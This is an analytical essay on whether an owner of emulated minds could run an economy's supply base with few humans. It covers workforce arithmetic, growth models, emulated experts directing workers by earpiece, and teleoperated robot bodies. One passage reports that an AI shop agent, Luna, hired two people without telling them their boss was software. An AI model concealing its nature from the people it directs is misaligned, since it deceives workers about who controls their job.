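The amount of work and the number of workers can come apart, because a person can be in only one place at a time. The figures that follow are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose the supply base has ten million workers at 100,000 sites, which is 100 per site, and machines take over 99 percent of the work. Counted in hours, the work left over is enough for

10,000,000 × 0.01 = 100,000 workers

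or one at each site, for 40 hours a week. A week has 168 hours. If something that only a person can fix might go wrong at any time, and the site can't wait, somebody has to be there at three in the morning as well. Covering one post around the clock takes 168/40 = 4.2 workers, so the total is

100,000 × 4.2 = 420,000 workers

They would be busy for about a quarter of their time on shift. Covering holidays and sick leave would raise the number of people needed to about five per site, and rules against working alone on high-voltage equipment would double it at some sites.

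Automating more than 95.8 percent of the work does not reduce this number further, because the remaining hours already amount to 4.2 workers per site, the minimum crew. At 99.9 percent, the remaining work would keep only 10,000 people busy, but the owner would still need 420,000. To need fewer, the owner would have to share crews between sites or have robots that can do everything on site, including rare, unplanned repairs.

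Let W be the number of workers today, a the share of the work that machines do, S the number of sites and k the number of sites that one crew can look after. Ignoring travel, the residual workforce is the larger of two numbers:

N = max[ W(1 − a), 4.2 × S/k ]

The value of k depends mostly on how long a site can run with a fault before it fails. If it can run for two days, the crew can be a day's drive away, but a furnace full of molten metal can't be left that long. Most electrical substations already have nobody inside and a crew that drives out when needed, and Microsoft's cylinder suggests that server halls could work the same way.

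Lee is right that 99 percent automation would not bring the number down to thousands, at least on these assumptions. Reaching 4,200 workers would require each crew to cover 100 sites and machines to do about 99.96 percent of the work. The owner could also try to concentrate production at fewer sites. A thousand sites, each with its own crew and a person always present, would need 4,200 workers, but power lines have to cross the country and mines have to be where the ore is. The same arithmetic does not support Lee's higher figures, since 420,000 is less than half of even one million.

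The estimate of 420,000 leaves out the people who look after those workers. In the United States, private education and health services employ 28.1 million people, or 17.6 percent of the payroll total. If the same share of the remaining workforce did this work, the 420,000 would need about 90,000 teachers, nurses and other carers, not counting the people who grew their food.

### One task in twenty

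The arithmetic behind Binder's twentyfold growth, in which people freed from nineteen tasks move to the twentieth, is simple. Suppose that each unit of output takes m hours of work, and that people must still do a share h of it. If L hours of human labor are available, the most the economy can produce is

Y = L/(h × m)

When people do every task, h = 1. When they do one task in twenty, h = 1/20, and the same people can support twenty times as much output. Binder expects that someone will have automated the remaining tasks by the time output has grown that much.

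That is a good answer to the claim that leaving five percent of tasks to people would prevent rapid growth. But in the same formula, if L is zero then Y is zero, however small h is. If people did only one task in twenty, an owner of the present American economy would need about eight million workers. If the owner then grew the economy twentyfold, as Binder's argument allows, production would again depend on all 159 million workers.

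Binder also notes that mining is only about one percent of output, so even a large increase in its costs would do little to slow growth. Miners would still be important, because although doubling their pay would barely raise an owner's total costs, a complete loss of copper would do serious harm once stocks ran out.

Binder's calculation assumes that the economy uses tasks in fixed proportions, like wheels and car bodies. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, allow for some flexibility. In their model, machines do a fraction β of all tasks with capital K, people do the rest with labor L, and output is

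Y = A[β^(1−ρ) K^ρ + (1−β)^(1−ρ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ < 0

where A is the general level of technology. The number ρ describes how far more of one task can make up for less of another, and the more negative it is, the less they can. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), which here lies between zero and one.

The formula contains both Binder's result and its limit. If capital grows without end while L and β stay the same, the first term disappears and output approaches

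Y = A × L × [1/(1−β)]^(1/(1−σ))

Without automation, output would be A × L. With one task in twenty left to people, 1/(1−β) is 20. If tasks can't replace each other at all (σ = 0), output can grow 20-fold, as Binder says. That figure is cautious, because output can grow 400-fold if σ is one-half.

If the people stop working, output in the model falls to zero. Because ρ is negative, L^ρ becomes infinite as L falls to zero, and the outer exponent turns this into zero output. The same happens at any level of automation below 100 percent and any σ below one, so the flexibility that raises the limit on growth from 20-fold to 400-fold doesn't protect the owner if all human work stops. The model's output falls to zero at once, but a real economy would first use up its stocks, so the time to failure matters.

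Workers in this position can also expect good pay. Aghion and colleagues describe one case in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, until the share left to people is close to zero. People still earn about two-thirds of national income, because their tasks are essential and expensive while everything the machines make has become cheap.

Other economists mostly argue about how much these "weak links" slow growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, are closer to Binder. They point out that bottlenecks often still allow a large one-time rise in output, and if automation is fast, that rise would itself be extremely fast growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect a slower process. In their simulation, automation spreads from task to task, and if AI continues the historical pattern, growth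 reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links. The paper is preliminary, and it measures past automation by asking ChatGPT, a step Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

Charles Jones, who worked on both weak-link models, also warns of this danger in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He writes that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may bring the risks forward, since damaging one link in a chain can do great harm. His example is a criminal who uses AI to hack the financial system. A strike at the power stations would exploit the same weakness.

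Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that growth eventually stops depending on people. He calls a task a bottleneck if output cannot keep growing unless more of the task is done or the task becomes limitlessly valuable. His examples include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, delivering goods and policing. In his model, α is the amount of computing needed to do one unit of a task, and an infinite α means that no amount of computing will do it. He proves that the economy in this model eventually automates every bottleneck, so the only jobs left exclusively to people are ones that growth does not require.

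But the proof assumes that α becomes finite for every task, because computers can control whatever machines the work requires. That is premise 4 of the argument about emulations. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) drops the assumption for physical work. If even one essential physical task has an infinite α, people remain necessary however much computing there is. They may also remain necessary if α is finite but very large and computing is limited. Copying emulations gives the owner more minds for a given amount of computing, but it can't make α finite for a physical task if no suitable body exists.

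Binder's reply also has a practical difficulty, which the formulas omit because they treat all labor as the same. The people freed from nineteen tasks have to be able to do the twentieth. An accountant who lost her job to an emulation, like millions of others in her position, would be physically able to do manual work but would not know how to splice a high-voltage cable.

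## Human workers directed by emulated experts

An accountant who has never spliced a cable might manage it if she wore a camera and an earpiece, and an emulated copy of an experienced lineworker watched and told her what to do. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee thought an AI could in theory run a whole society this way, a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. The arrangement needs no new machines, only phones, willing people and expert minds, which the emulation scenario already assumes.

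### An expert in the earpiece

Suppose a transformer at a substation is overheating.

1. The owner starts a copy of an emulated substation engineer from a saved state and connects her to the camera of whoever is nearest.
2. The engineer asks the worker to point the camera at the gauges and the cooling fans, and sees that one fan has stopped.
3. She tells the worker which switches to open, then has him hold a tester against each terminal while she reads the display, so that he touches nothing live.
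4. He swaps the fan as she describes each bolt and connector, and she checks the result through the camera.

An owner who uses emulated experts to direct human workers no longer has to find a human engineer or wait for one to train. An American electrician's apprenticeship usually lasts four or five years, but a safety briefing might replace most of it for a worker under expert direction. The same worker could fix a water pump that afternoon, directed by a different emulated expert. This matters at remote sites, where one worker could do jobs that now take several tradespeople.

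The owner still needs somebody who is willing to go to the substation and skilled enough to do the work. Welding a pipe takes practice that instructions cannot replace, and an engineer watching through a camera cannot feel that a bolt is about to strip.

Speech also conveys only part of the skill that makes an emulation valuable. A copied technician can send only words through an earpiece, and her tacit knowledge is what she finds hardest to put into words. Short instructions such as "a bit more, now stop" are often enough, but she won't be able to use some of her skill until she has robotic hands to control.

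### How well remote guidance works

Robert Kraut, Mark Miller and Jane Siegel tested remote guidance in 1996 by having people repair a bicycle. Those guided by a remote expert worked faster and more accurately than those working alone. Adding video to the voice link changed how the workers and experts talked but not how well they did. In a later bicycle experiment by Kraut, Siegel and Susan Fussell, pairs did better when the expert stood beside the worker than when they used an audio link, and a video link did not produce the same improvement. Cameras are much better now, so the gap may be smaller.

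Emergency dispatchers talk untrained callers through chest compressions over the phone, and patients whose callers get this help survive more often than patients who get no compressions before the ambulance arrives. Surgeons also guide operations by video, but the person holding the instruments is normally a trained surgeon.

So a novice can do a short, well-understood job under instruction. Maintaining high-voltage equipment for a year is much harder, and a mistake can kill the worker. Research on AI assistance in general gives only indirect support. Imas reports in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that studies of individual tasks mostly find the largest gains among less-skilled workers, which the earpiece arrangement would require. In data on the whole economy, though, skilled and well-paid people benefit more, perhaps because they are more likely to adopt the tools. Adoption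 would not be a problem for an owner who hands out the earpieces.

### The tenfold estimate

How much more could an economy make if minds like these directed all its manual workers? Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, put the gain at about tenfold for direction by AI. They imagine workers wearing phones with cameras and microphones, while the AI advises each of them in real time, coordinates large projects and uses the recordings to improve whole factories. Emulated foremen could do the same things, so the estimate applies to them too. It multiplies three factors:

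2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run organizations) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or roughly 10

Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a rough research note and say they are uncertain about the size of these gains.

The factor for better workers is based on differences between people in similar jobs. American laborers earn from $13 to $26 an hour. Within a single firm, one study of mostly manual jobs implies that a worker three standard deviations above the mean produces 1.6 times as much as the average worker, and a similar study implies 1.9 times. Fewer than one worker in 700 is that good, so a factor of two means making the average worker at least as productive as these rare workers are today. Part of their advantage comes from better methods, which an expert can explain by voice. Part also comes from stamina, manual skill gained through practice, and effort.

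The factor for better-run organizations rests on studies of firms, which imply that a firm two standard deviations above the mean is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as average. Davidson and Hadshar stop at two standard deviations because part of the difference comes from better equipment, which good advice can't quickly supply. Prices may account for another part, because economists often measure a firm's productivity from its revenue. A firm that can charge more than others therefore looks more productive, but not every firm can do this.

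Multiplying the twofold gap between workers by the threefold gap between firms is valid only if the two gaps have separate causes. The worker studies compare people inside the same firm, so good management doesn't inflate their results. But comparisons between firms can include differences in staff, because strong firms tend to attract strong workers. For example, if better staff multiply a top firm's output by 1.5 and better management multiplies it by 2, together they produce the threefold gap. Bringing every worker up to the top standard already includes the gain from better staff, so the combined gain is 2 × 2 = 4 instead of 6.

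There are enough people to double the manual workforce. If 37 percent of American payroll jobs can be done from home, about 59 million people hold such jobs. If two in five of them moved into construction, factories, mines, utilities and data centers, employment there would double. Equipping them would be harder. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman says that doubling a population can double output or more, but only after capital has had time to adjust. Until then, twice as many builders would share the same number of cranes. Under a common textbook rule, output is proportional to labor to the power two-thirds when equipment is fixed, so doubling the workers multiplies output by only 2^(2/3), or about 1.6.

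With both corrections, the total is 2 × 2 × 1.6, or about 6.4. I made up the split between staff and management, so this is not a better estimate than tenfold, but it shows how easily the estimate could shrink by a third or more. Some industries, such as steel and chemicals, would gain much less because their plants already run day and night and can't make more without more material. Firms in poorer countries might gain more, because many are further from the best current practice.

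A big gain in output wouldn't free the owner from needing workers. An owner who wants to produce the same output with fewer people can use only the factors for better workers and better organizations, because the remaining factor is hiring more people. If each person produces four times as much, a supply base that needed ten million workers would still need 2.5 million, which is a society the owner would have to govern.

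### People who already work for software

In 2026, businesses began very small tests of software that manages human staff. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to open a shop in San Francisco and make a profit. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), Luna hired two people but did not tell them up front that their boss would be software. It also scheduled no one for opening day, then got one of the two employees to come in at the last minute. Andon Labs' founders had to sign the lease and help with permits.

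One employee later arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and lost track of it. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and assess the employee. Humans at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The shop had made sales by then but no profit.

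Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026, where an agent called Mona does the hiring and ordering while human baristas make the coffee. The café took in more than $5,700 in its first weeks, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026), but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, much of it spent on setup. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for the café, which has no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. An emulated café manager would know about eggs and ovens, but she wouldn't know that this café had no stove until somebody told her or showed her the kitchen on camera.

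Luna and Mona hand out shifts and place orders, and the baristas already know how to make coffee. The "voice picking" that many warehouses have used for years is closer to directing a worker through an earpiece. The worker hears through a headset which shelf to walk to, reads back a code to confirm the location, and then hears how many items to take. People accept this job for ordinary wages, but directing it takes very little expertise, so it is better evidence that people would work this way than that expert instructions could make up for skills they lack.

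RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise tasks and pay people to do them. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes an agent helping to run a convention that noticed beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. For most listings, it is less clear whether an agent is doing the hiring. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 listings visible on February 20 and found that 99 had come through channels meant for software, which a person could also have used. The listings had drawn 50,953 applications, with a median payment of $25 per worker. Only 37 were marked as completed, and 35 of those showed no worker in any of the available places.

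A larger set of listings was no more impressive by May 31. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) counted 779 tasks, of which 378 required someone to act in the physical world. Only 72 were labeled as coming from an agent or bot, and 404 of the 779 had already been cancelled. Many called for evidence that the work had been done, including a photo in 37 percent of cases and some proof of identity in 31 percent. A live camera would remove some of the need for such evidence, because the emulated foreman would be able to watch the work.

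The applications show that plenty of people will offer to do paid work for software, but not that software can get much done through them. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) also points out that no contract or labor law was written for a hiring party that no legal system recognizes as a person. Andon Labs avoids this problem by formally employing the shop's staff itself, and an owner of emulations could do the same.

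### If the whole chip industry vanished

Chip factories are the hardest case for directing workers through an earpiece. If everyone in the industry vanished, as in Lee's thought experiment, nobody would be left to direct the many workers available. Cotra argued that AI systems could relearn the work by trial and error. She also argued that companies would already have trained them on the missing knowledge through reinforcement learning (practice with rewards for success), because automating the Taiwanese technician's work is profitable.

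Lee doubted that chip factories had much profit motive to replace their staff. Doing so would save thousands of salaries, but he wasn't sure that the factories would run much faster. He suspected that they had already automated most routine tasks and kept people mainly to fix machines that go wrong, which requires very specific knowledge and a willingness to work nights. Clara Collier, the moderator, answered that a shortage of trained people comes up whenever Americans discuss making more chips at home. If so, capturing what the technicians know would be quite profitable.

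Emulation offers a third way to get the knowledge, besides training people or rediscovering it. If somebody scanned a technician before she vanished, her copies would know which settings her machine needs, and they could direct novices the next morning in every factory that has the same machine.

But this preserves only the knowledge of people who were scanned, so a workforce copied from one or a few technicians would still have most of the gaps. Scanning everyone might be impossible because the method Hanson described takes the brain apart, and few healthy technicians would volunteer for that. Saved knowledge also goes out of date as factories change their processes every few years, so a copy has to keep learning from machines that she can see only through somebody else's camera.

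The copies would have to fill the gaps by trial and error. They could read every manual in an afternoon and argue over what to try, but a batch of advanced chips still takes around three months to pass through the factory. A problem that shows up only in finished chips and needs eight attempts in a row would therefore take about two years to solve. Tests of single steps are much quicker, and many machines could run different tests at once. Having some of the original experts would probably shorten Lee's decades considerably, but it is hard to say by how much.

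### Whether people would put up with it

Lee objected that people wouldn't tolerate the cameras and earpieces. *The First Human Fired by AI* (Pirate Wires, 2026) quotes one employee at Luna's shop calling it "the easiest job I've ever had". This is weak evidence against the objection, because Luna let months of lateness pass, and an emulated foreman who watched every movement would be far more demanding. Still, given the shop, the headsets and the large number of applications to RentAHuman, it seems likely that many people would take such a job if it paid well enough.

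Lee, though, was talking about a whole society run this way. A worker can follow an engineer's instructions about a cable without accepting the engineer's employer as a ruler. The Gulf monarchies' reliance on migrants without political rights suggests that the employer may not need that acceptance. Direction by earpiece also shortens the time needed to replace strikers, so strikers would have to persuade nearly everyone able to do manual work to refuse the job.

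If pay failed, the owner might try force, provided there were people or machines to apply it. An expert watching through the camera could notice a bolt left loose on purpose. But she would see only what the worker showed her, and a worker who hated the arrangement could obey every instruction exactly and volunteer nothing. The baristas in Stockholm told Mona about the stove, but frightened or resentful staff could have kept quiet and let the eggs go into the oven.

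## Emulated people operating robot bodies

An emulated expert with a robot body could directly use knowledge that she can't pass on through an earpiece, such as the feel of a bolt that is about to strip. An emulation of a plumber would start with his decades of practice at turning wrenches in tight spaces, so nobody would have to write software that tells a robot how to hold a pipe.

Roboticists currently have to teach robots this sort of skill one activity at a time. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2025) quotes his colleague Benjie Holson on the usual method. A person steers a robot through a 10-to-30-second activity, repeats it hundreds of times, and then trains a neural network to imitate the recordings. The resulting robot might be able to fold towels.

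How much emulation would help depends on why humanoid robots aren't already more useful. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Cotra leaned toward blaming the AI that controls the robots, while Lee blamed their hands and their tendency to wear out. Copied plumbers and electricians would remove most of the obstacle if Cotra is right, but if Lee is right, their robot bodies couldn't do much of what they know how to do.

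### Connecting a brain to a machine

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for brain emulation includes a body simulator, a program that translates between the brain's nerve signals and its surroundings and keeps track of the body's state. The simulation is *adequate* if it gives the emulation enough information to act, and *convincing* if it feels like the original body. An adequate simulation could be enough for an owner who only wants the emulation to do a job such as fixing pipes.

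The simplest way to control a robot is probably to give the emulated brain a simulated arm and have the robot copy it. The brain sends its usual commands to simulated muscles, the simulated elbow bends, and motors bend the robot's elbow by the same angle. Engineers would also have to model the spinal cord, which handles reflexes and coordinates many of the muscles, unless the original scan included it. Human operators already control robots in nearly the same way, by moving their own arms while the robot follows, so their results are a good guide to what emulations could do.

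Researchers have connected simulated brains to simulated bodies only for tiny animals. In December 2024, a team in Beijing published a simulated roundworm in which a model of 136 of the worm's 302 neurons moves a soft body toward food. A simulated fruit fly published in *Nature* in 2025 can walk and fly, but its controller is an artificial network that learned by trial and error, not a copy of a fly's brain.

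Experiments with paralyzed people come closer to what an emulation would need. Surgeons have implanted electrodes in the brains of several volunteers, who can then move a robot arm by trying to move their own. Sharlene Flesher and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2021 that one man took a median of 20.9 seconds to pick up and move objects when he guided the arm by sight alone. When the system also stimulated the touch area of his brain as the robot's fingers pressed on something, the median fell to 10.2 seconds. Electrodes reach a few hundred neurons at best, but the owner of an emulation could read or change any neuron in the model.

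The brain also needs to know where its limbs are. Ian Waterman, who lost this sense and all touch below the neck after an illness at 19, took more than a year to learn to walk again. He did it by watching his legs, and he collapsed if the lights went out. Robots already measure their joint angles precisely, so engineers would only have to translate the readings for the emulated brain. Touch is harder because most robot hands have few or no touch sensors.

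### Distance and delay

*Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators* (2020) notes that when an operator controls a robot directly, performance falls and control becomes unstable as the delay grows. An operator who can't yet see that the arm has stopped keeps pushing, then pulls back too far.

Emulations could tolerate more network delay than human operators. In a living person, a touch on the fingertip takes about 20 milliseconds to reach the brain, and a command takes about 20 more to reach the hand. An emulation has no nerves, so signals could travel over the network for those 40 milliseconds instead. Light in an optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the computer could be up to 4,000 kilometers from the robot. Cameras, video compression and motors would use up some of that time, but one data center could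 still serve a large country. A link through a satellite in geostationary orbit, with a delay of about half a second, would be far too slow for fine work.

However, the robots that repair the network would also depend on it. If a storm cut the only cable to a region, the copied lineworkers would lose control of the robots needed to repair it. The owner could run some of the lineworkers on computers near the robots, but would then have more sites to maintain.

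### Getting used to an unfamiliar body

A plumber learns the trade with their own arms, and a robot body will have different proportions, joints and strength. People adjust to such changes quite well. At the ANA Avatar XPRIZE, a four-year competition for remotely operated robots, teams had at most an hour to train the judges who operated their robots. *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition* (Hauser, Watson et al., 2024) describes operators learning to work around a robot's faults, for example by positioning the arm differently when some of its fingers didn't work.

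The choice of body also affects how quickly an operator can work. In tests with *TeleMoMa* (2024), a system for steering several kinds of robot through the same interface, operators finished sooner with a robot that had more joints. In simulation, a robot with longer arms was faster at tabletop tasks.

An owner of emulations would have to put a worker through this adjustment only once for each model of robot. An emulated plumber could spend two years getting used to a new model, and every later copy of that plumber would start with that experience. The owner would have a good reason to buy very few models of robot, since each would require its own training.

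### How much slower remote hands are

People have long used remote control to work in places they can't go. Binder notes that operators have handled radioactive material this way since the late 1940s and have also built structures underwater and performed surgery. In 1998, engineers at JET, a fusion reactor in England, used remotely controlled arms with force feedback to replace parts inside the reactor without anyone going in. But people use remote control in such projects because direct work is too dangerous, so the projects don't show whether remote work is fast enough to compete with direct work.

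In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) timed ten household tasks done with bare hands and with four ways of controlling a pair of robot arms, with 40 attempts at each task for every method. The quickest of the four was their own method, in which a program trained on earlier attempts predicts when a movement is likely to fail and makes the controls harder to push that way.

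| Task | Bare hands (seconds) | Fastest remote method (seconds) | Times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel | 22 | 157 | 7.1 |
| Take a pen from a holder and uncap it | 7 | 31 | 4.4 |
| Pour water | 12 | 78 | 6.5 |
| Open a box and measure it | 23 | 144 | 6.3 |
| Pass a cup between hands | 8 | 60 | 7.5 |
| Take the lids off three bowls | 14 | 78 | 5.6 |
| Pick up a spoon | 19 | 174 | 9.2 |
| Scoop salt | 9 | 37 | 4.1 |
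| Scoop rice | 11 | 41 | 3.7 |
| Scoop soybeans | 12 | 44 | 3.7 |

Across all ten tasks, the remote method took 6.2 times as long as bare hands. It succeeded in 394 of 400 attempts, almost as often as people using their hands. Operators using a virtual-reality system took 10.7 times as long as bare hands and failed in nearly a quarter of attempts, even though they had more than three months' experience with remote control. Nineteen seconds is strangely long for a person to pick up a spoon by hand, so the true gap for that task may be even wider.

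The comparison also gives a rough idea of how much force feedback helps. One of the systems pushes back on the operator's controls when the robot meets resistance. Operators using it were faster in nine of the ten tasks than those using a similar system without feedback, and their success rate was 90 percent, compared with 82 percent. The two systems differ in other ways too, so feedback may not account for all of the improvement.

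Sixteen people did better with a much finer instrument, an eye-surgery tool that they moved by hand and by remote control in *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026). On the fourth attempt, they took a median of 37.2 seconds by hand and 111 seconds remotely, about three times as long, and the gap was still narrowing with practice. Under remote control, they moved the tool along a shorter path but at a quarter of the speed, and broke the task into 58 separate movements instead of about 16.

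The 2022 XPRIZE final tested a longer sequence of work. Judges steered robots around a 40-meter course with ten tasks, including flipping a switch, picking out a heavy canister by its weight and finding a rough rock by touch alone. Only four of the 17 finalists completed the course. The fastest took 5 minutes 50 seconds and the slowest of the four took almost 25 minutes. Hauser and colleagues give no time for a person doing the course without a robot. A person could probably finish in two minutes or less, so the fastest robot would have taken at least about three times as long.

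More teams failed at using a power drill to remove a door than at any other task. The operator had to lift the drill, put one robot finger on the trigger and line up the tip with a bolt, and many dropped it. Teams with force feedback, meaning controls that pushed back on the operator's arm, completed about three more tasks than the others. But judges also rated those teams' picture and sound more highly, which force feedback can't explain, so Hauser and colleagues suspect that these teams were simply better prepared.

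Working through a robot arm sometimes hardly slows a task. *Robotic versus Human Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound* (2025) compared a remotely controlled robot arm with a human assistant who followed a distant expert's guidance. Scan times on a practice model differed by only 1.8 percent, although the assistant pressed more lightly and steadily. An emulated expert directing a person would therefore have had no advantage in speed over one controlling that robot. But ultrasound only requires sliding a probe over a surface, not grasping objects.

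Some of the slowness comes from poor equipment. In *Re-expression of manual expertise through semi-automatic control of a teleoperated system* (2024), operators succeeded about as often as people working directly, but took much longer. The researchers blamed the ordinary industrial robot they used, and planned to try a purpose-built arm. A human operator also has to wear a headset and gloves that fit badly and transmit only some of what the robot senses. An emulation could avoid that because the robot's readings would go straight into its simulated nerves, so results from human teleoperation probably understate what an emulation could do with the same robot.

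### Brooks on touch

Brooks, who co-founded iRobot, the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, spends most of his essay arguing that robots will not learn dexterity from their current training. Companies such as Figure and Tesla plan to train humanoid robots on videos of people using their hands. Brooks argues that these videos leave out most of what matters, because a camera can't record how hard someone squeezes or what she feels. He says speech recognition, image labeling and language models succeeded partly because engineers already had good ways to record and process sound, pictures and text, whereas no one has an equivalent for touch.

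Brooks also doubts that these companies are teaching robots the right thing. Most current methods train robots to go directly from sensor readings to the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust how they carry it out. He concludes that the first profitable humanoid robot with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Scientific American contrasts this with a March 2025 forecast by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who called it "a few-years-away problem".

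Emulation would make most of this argument irrelevant, because a plumber's brain has learned from a lifetime of real touch and already has the plans. But Brooks also argues that robot hands fall short of human ones, which would limit a copied plumber as much as any other operator. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Other sensors in the muscles and tendons measure stretch and force. Brooks says that nobody has made jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use, and most robots still have a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s.

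He describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden that come close to testing an emulation in a robot hand. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anesthetized, she fumbles, drops a match she cannot pick up again, and takes four times as long. She still had a skilled brain, a human hand and all her other senses. The videos show only one person, and she might have improved with practice. But most robot hands lack much more than fingertip sensation.

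Clara Collier, moderating Cotra and Lee's debate, mentioned a common reply to Brooks, that robot hands could make up for poor touch with infrared and other sensors. Self-driving cars already use radar and lidar to make up for seeing less well than people. That approach may work better for an AI, which can learn from scratch to use any sensor, than for an emulation. A copied plumber expects signals from human skin, so somebody would need to translate infrared readings into something he can feel. Crude translations can still work. Several XPRIZE teams played a sound to tell the operator that a rock was rough.

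A reader of Brooks's essay raised the case of a woman who was born without touch and has a job. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk, and that videos show that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires. A person without touch can't reach into a bag and pull out the right object without looking. Similarly, an emulated electrician in a robot body without touch couldn't feel for a loose wire behind a panel. Brooks has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid companies for investors, but the facts about touch don't depend on that.

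### Hooks in place of hands

Binder thinks that hands matter much less than this suggests. Amputees farm, weld and do many other jobs with split-hook prostheses, which he describes as two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch. He also notes that industrial arms have been more precise and more powerful than human arms for over fifty years, but lacked a mind that could see what they were doing.

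The prosthesis example fits emulations better than it fits the AI systems Binder was writing about, since it combines a human brain with a very simple hand. But most people who use a hook have another hand with normal touch, which can do the delicate part of the job while the hook holds things still. They can also feel how hard the hook is gripping, because they pull its cable with their shoulders. Binder gives no figures for how quickly hook users work or which jobs they had to give up.

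His stronger point is that work requires dexterity partly because people designed the tools for hands, and a robot doesn't have to use those tools. Operators struggled to put a robot finger on the trigger of the XPRIZE drill, but if the drill had been part of the arm, with an electronic switch, they would have had no trigger to press. An owner who builds a new factory could design every part of it this way.

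The substations, pumps and pipes in the existing supply base, however, are full of clips, valves and connectors meant for human fingers, often in places a person can barely reach. Robots would have to repair this equipment as it is until the owner had replaced it all.

### A body that works 168 hours a week

A robot can be slower than a person and still do as much in a week, because it can work more hours. If a robot body worked all 168 hours of the week, with fresh copies of its emulated operator taking over from tired ones, it could take 168/40 = 4.2 times as long on each job and still match a person who works 40 hours.

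No machine runs all the time. If a is the share of the week in which the body is available for work, it can match the worker as long as it is no slower than

s = 168 × a / 40

At 80 percent availability, s is 3.36, or about 3.4. The remaining 34 hours would be for charging, repairs and moving between jobs.

In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the fastest remote method took less than 4.2 times as long as bare hands in only three of the ten tasks, and never less than 3.4 times as long. At 80 percent availability, an owner would need 1.1 to 2.7 pairs of arms to replace one worker, depending on the task. The operators of the eye-surgery tool, who took three times as long, would meet both thresholds. The woman with numb fingertips, who took four times as long, would meet only the 4.2 threshold, which assumes nonstop work.

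Direct signals to the brain might improve these figures a lot. If an emulation gained as much from touch as Flesher's volunteer did, and took half as long as Zhou's operators, seven of the ten tasks would fall below 3.4. This is only an illustration, because the volunteer did a different task with different equipment, and the robot would still need good touch sensors.

A machine body more than 3.4 times slower than a human could still be used, but the owner would need more than one per worker, so its use depends mostly on price. The calculation also applies the slowdown to the whole working week, although manual workers spend many hours walking, waiting, looking and planning. If only half of a job is handwork and a robot takes six times as long over that half, the whole job takes 3.5 times as long.

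Brooks was asked whether robots could make up for being slow by working around the clock. He answered that his argument was that current methods would not let robots learn the tasks at all, and that it was not about speed. An emulation has already learned the tasks, so the robot's speed would matter much more.

But for some jobs, more hours can't make up for slow work. If a crew takes six hours to do a one-hour repair, the power stays off for five more hours. Concrete sets and hot metal cools at the same rate no matter how slow the worker is. Two slow robots can't replace one electrician in a crawl space that has room for only one robot.

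### Fast minds and heavy arms

An owner might hope to make up the lost time by running the emulations faster. This helps only with the part of a job that consists of thinking. If m is the time the body spends moving, p is the time it spends waiting for the mind, and the mind runs k times faster than a human brain, the job takes

t = m + p/k

If a job takes 60 seconds of movement and 40 seconds of pauses, a mind running ten times faster would shorten it from 100 seconds to 64, and no mind could get it below 60. The many short movements in the eye-surgery experiment suggest that remote operators pause a lot, so a faster mind could recover some of the lost time. It would help less when operators move slowly because they can't feel what they are touching.

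Robot movements are hard to speed up. Swinging an arm through the same arc in half the time takes four times the acceleration, and therefore four times the force. The motors must deliver four times the energy in half the time, so they need eight times the power. Moving ten times faster takes 100 times the force and 1,000 times the power, which would tear most machines apart. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human's would experience a ten-second crane swing as nearly three hours.

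Network delay would also seem longer to a fast mind. Hanson calculates that emulations running a thousand times faster than humans would have to be within 15 kilometers of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Any robot body they controlled would have to be about as close.

Running the mind slower would often be cheaper. At one-sixth of human speed, a mind costs about a sixth as much per hour, so a robot that takes six times as long to do a job need not use more computing. But objects would still fall at their normal speed. A mind slowed sixfold would see a dropped wrench accelerate 36 times as fast, and would have no chance of catching it. Emulations can change speed by changing hardware, so an owner might run them slowly for routine movements and at full speed when handling anything that could slip.

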